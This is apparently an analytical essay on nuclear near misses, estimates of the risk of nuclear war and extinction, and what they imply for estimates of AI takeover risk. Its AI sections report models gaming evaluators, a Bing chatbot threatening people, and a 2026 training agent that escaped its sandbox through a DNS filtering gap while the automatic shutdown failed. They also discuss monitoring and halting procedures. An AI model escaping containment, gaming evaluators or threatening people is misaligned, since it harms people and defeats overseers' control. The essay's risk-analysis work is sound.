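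People who agree on the facts of a near miss can still disagree about whether it shows a weak system or one that catches its errors. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras 2019) sets out both readings. One of its examples is an American B-52 that took a wrong course over Alaska on 23 August 1962 while carrying at least three thermonuclear weapons. The crew flew about 1,300 miles without noticing. Ground controllers in Alaska spotted the mistake and turned the plane around when it was 300 miles from Soviet airspace, probably already within range of Soviet fighters.

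The controllers caught the error, which supports Tertrais, but they caught it late, which supports Lewis and colleagues. A better way to judge the danger is to count what else would have had to go wrong before a war began. If the controllers had missed the bomber, Soviet fighters would still have had to find it, and one government would still have had to respond with nuclear weapons. That was unlikely in August 1962, but it would have been much more likely two months later, during the missile crisis.

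The June 1980 alarm also gives some support to both sides. NORAD checked the displays against its sensors within minutes. But *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* finds no reasonable explanation for why officers escalated the alarm after that check. They had checklists to follow, and the article argues that a human in the loop guarantees little when procedures assume an attack could come at any minute.

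### Estimates of the risk of war

The expected rate of nuclear war is the rate of near misses multiplied by the probability that a near miss escalates to war. One near miss a year with a 1% chance of escalating would mean one war per century on average. Researchers know roughly how often near misses happen but disagree widely about how likely they are to escalate.

*Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) explains an estimate of the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war that Hellman, an engineering professor at Stanford, first published in 2008. He considered only wars that grow out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis (6% a year), one of which did (33%). He gave a crisis a 10–50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and gave that use a 10–50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying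 the four probabilities gives 0.02–0.5% a year. The first two come from a tiny sample and the last two from judgement. Hellman called the result a lower bound because it left out every other route to war. He wrote that even this risk was equal to that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

Hellman's later estimate, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, is simpler and higher, at about 1% a year, within a factor of three either way. He argues that 10% is too high because the world has survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, and at that rate it would have had only about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving. He thinks 0.1% is too low because one major crisis every 66 years means about 15 in 1,000 years, and at least one of those would probably end in nuclear war. His argument against 0.1% is weak, since that rate already gives a 63% chance of war within 1,000 years.

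In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches. They used American records from 1977 to 1983, which show between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year and either none or two serious ones. They assumed that in calm periods leaders would consider launching only if both satellites and radar reported an attack, while in a crisis a report from one type of sensor could be enough. They put the chance of a crisis at 0–6% a year, with 2% most likely, and ran the model 10,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs.

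The model's median result was 0.9% a year and its mean was 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. The median fell to 0.3% under the assumption that nobody would launch on a false alarm outside a crisis. The model also treats Soviet and Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet commanders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, it probably overstates the risk on that side. The paper warns that some of its inputs are likely too high, but also that the model leaves out many ways for the system to fail.

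Baum and colleagues mapped 14 routes to nuclear war but did not calculate its probability. To do that, they would have had to judge how close each of their 60 incidents came to war, and they cite Lewis and Tertrais to show that experts disagree about this.

Simon Beard, who studies human extinction, compared the published estimates, including one by Carl Lundgren and an expert survey by Dennis and Armstrong. He concluded that the risk of nuclear war is probably around 0.1% a year and could be considerably higher. The estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things.

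| Source | Chance of what | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later chapter | Major nuclear war by any route | About 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | Median 0.9% |
| Lundgren, cited by Beard | Nuclear war, averaged over 66 years | Above 1% |
| Dennis and Armstrong, cited by Beard | Nuclear war that could cause extinction | About 0.05% |

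Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in a century is equivalent to about 0.05% a year. A risk of 1% a year would give a 63% chance over a century, so Ord is much more optimistic about avoiding war than Hellman.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed some estimates up sharply. In October 2022 Hellman compared the risk before the invasion to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the wartime risk to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk rises from about 1% to about 17%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected other forecasts from that autumn. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months, but only a 1.6% chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine. Six weeks later another group, Good Judgment, put the chance of a Russian detonation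 in Ukraine at 5%.

### What a longer list adds

Finding more near misses may not raise these estimates, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose there have been N near misses and no nuclear war, and that before looking at the record, a researcher considers every escalation probability from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). Bayes' theorem then gives a mean escalation probability of 1/(N + 2). Barrett and colleagues use the same method for some steps in their model.

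With 10 near misses in 80 years, the estimated rate of war is 10/80 × 1/12, or about 1.0% a year. With 60, it is 60/80 × 1/62, or about 1.2%. The estimate barely changes because each extra near miss raises the rate of near misses but also lowers the estimated chance that the next one will escalate, since it ended without war. Both results are close to 1/80, so they mostly reflect the length of the record.

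The prior matters much more. A uniform prior means assuming, before seeing any evidence, that a near miss has a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war, which is absurd for an incident like a faulty chip. If the prior instead has an average of 1% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99), the mean escalation probability after N near misses without war is 1/(N + 100). The estimated rate of war then falls to about 0.1% a year with 10 near misses and 0.5% with 60. The number of near misses now makes more difference, but even with 60 the estimate is less than half the uniform prior's.

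Evidence about how close each incident came to war can improve on both calculations, because the expected number of wars is the sum of the individual escalation probabilities. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had a 10–50% chance of becoming a nuclear war, as Ord thinks, it contributes 0.1–0.6% a year when averaged over 80 years. Fifty false alarms with a one in 10,000 chance each would add less than 0.01% a year, so almost all the risk in this estimate comes from the Cuban crisis. Lewis and colleagues warn that many more incidents may still be secret, but those would change the estimate much only if some were nearly as dangerous as the Cuban crisis.

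It is difficult, however, to judge how close a crisis came to nuclear war. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) reports that scholars agree little about how such crises work. Some think that nuclear weapons suppress the temptation to escalate at every level. Someone who accepts that theory will give the Cuban crisis a much lower probability of escalation than Ord does, even when using the same documents.

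### Whether survivors see a biased record

All these estimates treat the absence of nuclear war as evidence. That could be misleading because nobody would be left to observe a catastrophe that killed everyone (an observation selection effect).

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, worked out how large the effect could be. Suppose a catastrophe had probability P in some past period and would leave observers with probability Q. Observers can exist in a history without the catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or in one where the catastrophe happened and left survivors, which has probability PQ. The chance that observers find the catastrophe in their past is therefore:

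PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If Q is 1, this equals P and there is no bias. As Q approaches zero, observers almost never find a catastrophe in their past, however likely it was.

Suppose P was 0.3 for nuclear war. If Q is 0.98, in line with Ord's estimate of a 2% chance that a war would end humanity's potential, the formula gives about 0.30, so the bias is negligible. If Q is 0.1, it gives about 0.04, and survivors would underestimate the risk by a factor of seven. The bias is small, then, if nuclear war usually leaves survivors. It is somewhat larger under theories that give more weight to histories with more people. If a war halved the later population, Q would in effect be 0.5 and the formula would give 0.18.

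In 2010 Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed the idea further and called it the "anthropic shadow". Tegmark and Bostrom had already warned in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security about cosmic disasters. They used the ages of planets to derive a limit on the risk without this bias, but note that it does not cover nuclear war. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias.

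Much of this dispute is about whether people can use their own existence as evidence. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill everyone had a probability of either 10% or 90%, and both were equally plausible at first. People had a 90% chance of surviving in the first case and a 10% chance in the second, so anyone who counts survival as evidence should favour the lower risk by nine to one. Anyone who takes their own existence for granted should still find both equally plausible. With a Q of 0.98, the two approaches give almost the same answer about nuclear war.

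### From nuclear war to extinction

Most people would probably survive the explosions in a nuclear war, so the chance of extinction depends mainly on the food supply. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that smoke from even a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, but they note that the most extreme nuclear winter scenarios remain controversial. Ord thinks that after a full-scale war most places might be unable to grow most crops for about five years. But survivors could plant hardier crops, build greenhouses, fish and perhaps farm algae. New Zealand and south-eastern Australia are unlikely targets, and the surrounding ocean would reduce the cooling there, so they might keep most of their technology and institutions.

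Other estimates of the risk are lower than Ord's. His 1 in 1,000 over a century is about 10 in a million per year. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, have put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 4 in a million per year until 2050. One calculation from within the effective altruism movement came to 6 in a trillion. It used a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the world could no longer produce enough food for everyone, on the grounds that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. But the typical lifespan of a species is a poor guide to its chances during a global famine.

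*Probing the Improbable* (2008), which Ord co-wrote, gives another, more general reason to distrust such tiny numbers. The chance of a mistake in a calculation can be much larger than the risk it estimates. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a trillion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million. Experts do make such mistakes. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, wrongly left the bomb's lithium-7 out of their calculations, and fallout from the explosion killed a Japanese fisherman. The chance of error is a good reason to doubt the estimate of 6 in a trillion, but it does not show that the risk is as high as Ord's figure.

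Some people who think Ord overestimates the chance of nuclear war directly causing extinction still consider it a serious existential risk because of what might follow. A war that destroyed Russia and the NATO countries could end international cooperation and leave dictatorships in control of most of the world, perhaps permanently. Governments might also release biological weapons during the fighting. Sceptics reply that there is little evidence about how likely these outcomes are. Ord's 2% covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so it should be higher than an estimate of extinction alone.

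## What the nuclear record adds to estimates of AI risk

Ord puts the existential risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. Nuclear near misses are not part of the calculation and can affect it only indirectly, through what they suggest about how people handle dangerous technology.

### How Ord reached 1 in 10

Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues that the estimate is the product of a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within a century and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1).

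Ord based the 50% partly on his own knowledge of AI and partly on surveys in which AI experts and the public gave about the same figure. To support the 20%, he argued that humans control the future of life on Earth because of their intelligence and ability to learn and work together, so an AI that surpassed them could take that control away. He added that the researchers trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. Ord would also count it as an existential catastrophe if an AI took control but kept people alive for its own purposes.

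The near misses are not evidence about whether anyone will build such an AI, so they can bear only on the 20%. The other factor, the chance that it is built, has changed more since 2020. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, by which he means roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years, which implies about a 90% chance within a century. He kept that median in a July interview and said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. 80000_Hours (2026) summarised the interview in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

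If the second factor stays at 20%, the product is 90% × 20% = 18%. It rises to 20% if such AI is certain to arrive. The comparison is rough because "transformative" and "more intelligent than humanity" are different thresholds.

Ord has not made this revision. In *The Precipice Revisited*, in February 2024, he said that none of his estimates had "moved that far" and called the picture for AI mixed. When 80,000 Hours asked him in 2025 whether the 1 in 10 had gone up or down, he answered, "I'm not sure." If the first factor were 90%, keeping the 1 in 10 would imply about an 11% chance of losing control, roughly half his original figure.

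Ord does have reasons to be more hopeful about control. The leading systems of 2019 learned by playing games and learned nothing about human values. Language models learned about those values from human writing, and at first they did not pursue goals of their own. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers arrived at this design because it was the easiest to build, not because it was safer. That was also luck, and it bears more directly on AI risk than anything that happened in 1962, but it may not last. In Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that newer training methods have made the models behave more like agents again, and that some try to work out what their examiners want to hear and exploit it.

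### Willingness to run the risk

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people might switch on an AI even if it stood a real chance of ending human control. He said that governments had built nuclear arsenals despite a comparable danger, and that some of their analysts had counted mutual destruction as an advantage.

The first nuclear test is a closer parallel to AI than any of the near misses, because a small group accepted a risk on behalf of everyone else, relying on its own estimate of that risk. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction that would burn off the oceans. They thought this unlikely, though many worried that their calculations had missed something, and as far as anyone knows, nobody told the president.

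Ord thinks something similar could happen with AI even if most developers are careful, because those who most underestimate the danger will be the ones who go ahead. Suppose ten groups could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Nuclear history also contains evidence of restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their bomber forces, and sawed planes in half on the runway so the other side could see the damage from the air. Ord told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that this method took years of thought to devise, and that people who dismiss the idea of a verifiable AI agreement between the United States and China have often spent less than a day on the problem. The nuclear record shows that governments will run enormous risks and can also agree to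 reduce them, but neither fact gives a probability of an AI catastrophe.

### Losing control under pressure

In October 1962, Khrushchev could not rely on his own anti-aircraft crews, and Kennedy did not know about the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. The head of an AI company could be just as badly informed about what its staff and systems are doing, especially when racing competitors. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord worried that competition between the largest technology companies would push AI developers into riskier releases and make it much harder for them to "pull the emergency brake".

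Ord's example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in 2023. Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 before its partner OpenAI had finished the model's safety training. The chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had written about it and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord thinks it was acting out a character and did not really want revenge. The episode is still good evidence that a large company will release a system it does not control well to challenge a rival.

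However, a catastrophe from unaligned AI requires both an AI with harmful goals and people who fail to stop it. The Cold War provides no evidence about an AI's goals, because missiles do not have goals. Suppose, for illustration, that Ord's 20% is a 40% chance of harmful goals times a 50% chance that people fail to stop the AI. If he raised the 50% to 60% because of the near misses, the 20% would become 24% and his overall estimate would rise from 10% to 12%. That is a small change for an estimate this uncertain. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a figure of 2% would not be all that different from his.

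### Whether someone always steps in

The Cold War near misses offer limited reassurance about AI, even if someone always caught the mistake in time, because anyone who steps in needs enough time, the right information and a way to stop what is happening. But if the popular stories exaggerate what Arkhipov and Petrov did, avoiding nuclear war may have depended less on exceptional individuals and more on procedures, such as what Podvig describes as the Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before firing. If so, AI developers would need procedures that are at least as good.

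The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has done a lot to make Arkhipov and Petrov famous. The institute gave its first Future of Life Award to Arkhipov in 2017 and its second to Petrov. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark asks what would have happened if B-59 had been a fully autonomous submarine, or if an AI that followed protocol had replaced Petrov. Such an AI would presumably have passed on the warning as genuine.

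That is plausible for a simple program, which would not have shared Petrov's distrust of the system. But if Podvig is right, the protocol also included waiting for explosions. Replacing Petrov with a computer would have been much more dangerous if computers had also replaced the officers above him, or if someone had removed the wait.

Tegmark's argument also concerns a different danger from Ord's. He warns against automating nuclear forces with machines that follow instructions too rigidly, whereas an unaligned AI would act on goals its makers did not intend. Today's AI models are less rigid than the program Tegmark imagines, and one might well flag five missiles as an odd first strike. But nobody can be sure it would do so in a real crisis, because there are so few real cases to test it on.

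### Where the comparison breaks down

Ord told Metacast that comparing AI with nuclear weapons works well in some ways but not in others. He prefers to compare AI with nuclear technology as a whole, including power stations, because AI has both military and civilian uses and the civilian ones may be dangerous too.

Nuclear deterrence gives leaders a strong reason for restraint, since an attack invites retaliation. AI companies have no equivalent reason, and one that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary joint pause with rival companies but that agreement might be difficult.

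*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments supply the missing deterrent. Under the proposal, which is modelled on mutual assured destruction, states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects. Ord argued in July 2026 that a race for AI dominance is dangerous because China would have a strong incentive to strike first if the United States came close to an AI that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent. The Cold War near misses would then be directly relevant, because the AI race would have caused a nuclear crisis.

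AI could also give people less warning than nuclear weapons did. A misaligned model that helped design its successor could pass on its goals. And if AI compressed five years of research progress into one, society could miss the smaller accidents that normally lead to regulation.

Other differences favour AI. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear war with real weapons, but developers can test a model before release and correct its faults. Ord thinks progress will probably be gradual enough for humans to stay involved. He also told 80,000 Hours that the first very capable systems might cost perhaps $10,000 an hour to run, which would limit their effects while researchers studied them. Current models often reason in readable language, whereas Kennedy had less evidence of Khrushchev's thinking. But that reasoning is not always an accurate guide to a model's goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused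 AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out. The large benefits of AI give companies a reason to make it reliable, though stopping would mean giving up those benefits.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject policies modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to spread over decades. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that restricting it to a few organisations would leave society less resilient. This is a good objection to treating AI models like warheads, but slow adoption does not protect against an accident inside an AI company.

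### What would count as an AI near miss

Such an accident happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An AI agent training on search tasks was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into addresses, and reached a chatbot service on the public internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

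This was a real failure, not an exercise, and more than one safeguard broke down. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. But a near miss must also have been able to lead to a named catastrophe, and much more would have had to go wrong for this incident to lead to an existential one. The model would have needed goals that conflicted with human interests, the ability to act on them on a huge scale, and a way to continue after it was discovered. Nothing in the reports suggests that it had any of these. The loss of control was serious but still far from catastrophe, as it was when an American bomber strayed towards Soviet airspace in August 1962. The incident was more plausibly a near miss for a smaller disaster, such as an attack on another organisation's computers.

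The incident also tested a rule that OpenAI had announced in August. According to Fortune, staff must immediately pause a training run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Under launch on warning, by contrast, leaders who are still unsure when time runs out are under pressure to fire. AI developers can treat every unexplained alarm as real because stopping a training run by mistake wastes time and money, whereas launching missiles by mistake could start a war. In September, however, the run continued long after the alert. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

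OpenAI disclosed the breach within a week, whereas the story of B-59 took more than thirty years to come out. But outsiders still depend mainly on the company's own account of what happened. As with nuclear near misses, counting such incidents would not give a rate of catastrophe.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that effective altruists have put forward alarming estimates of existential risk without enough evidence. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he questions the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace until it far surpasses humans. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that a bottleneck in any one part of the process can slow the whole.

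In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord said he would start with a probability somewhere between 5% and 95% that humans lose control to a more intelligent AI, and saw no reason to start near zero and wait for proof. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that this approach could make people worry most about whatever they understand least. Ord agreed that a risk needs some specific argument behind it. He said he would be much less concerned about AI without the analogy to human intelligence and the arguments that a goal-seeking AI would have reasons to deceive people. His estimate therefore depends on those arguments, and the nuclear near misses cannot replace them.

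Nuclear history does give Ord's argument some support. As he told Metacast, people lived with nuclear weapons for 38 years before scientists worked out that nuclear winter might threaten humanity. The lack of a well-understood way for a powerful technology to cause a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe.

Ord has moved closer to Thorstad's view of self-improving AI. He said in July 2026 that an intelligence explosion probably will not happen, though he still finds one credible. Thorstad's argument thus counts against the fastest scenarios, but much of Ord's concern remains, because he thinks even a temporary acceleration could let AI's capabilities advance faster than safety work.

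Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) is instead about the value of reducing risk. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and every century carries the same existential risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × v, whatever r is. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 1% or 20%, because a high risk in later centuries leaves less of a future to save.

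This result challenges the claim that high risk makes reducing it enormously valuable, but it does not show that Ord's 1 in 10 is too high. Ord replies that the risk will not stay constant, since humanity will either reduce it or fail to survive for long. His use of the near misses makes that reply harder to defend, because if he holds that the human failings of 1962 persist, he needs to explain why later generations would overcome them. He also has a reason to act that does not depend on the distant future. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, more than the Second World War caused.
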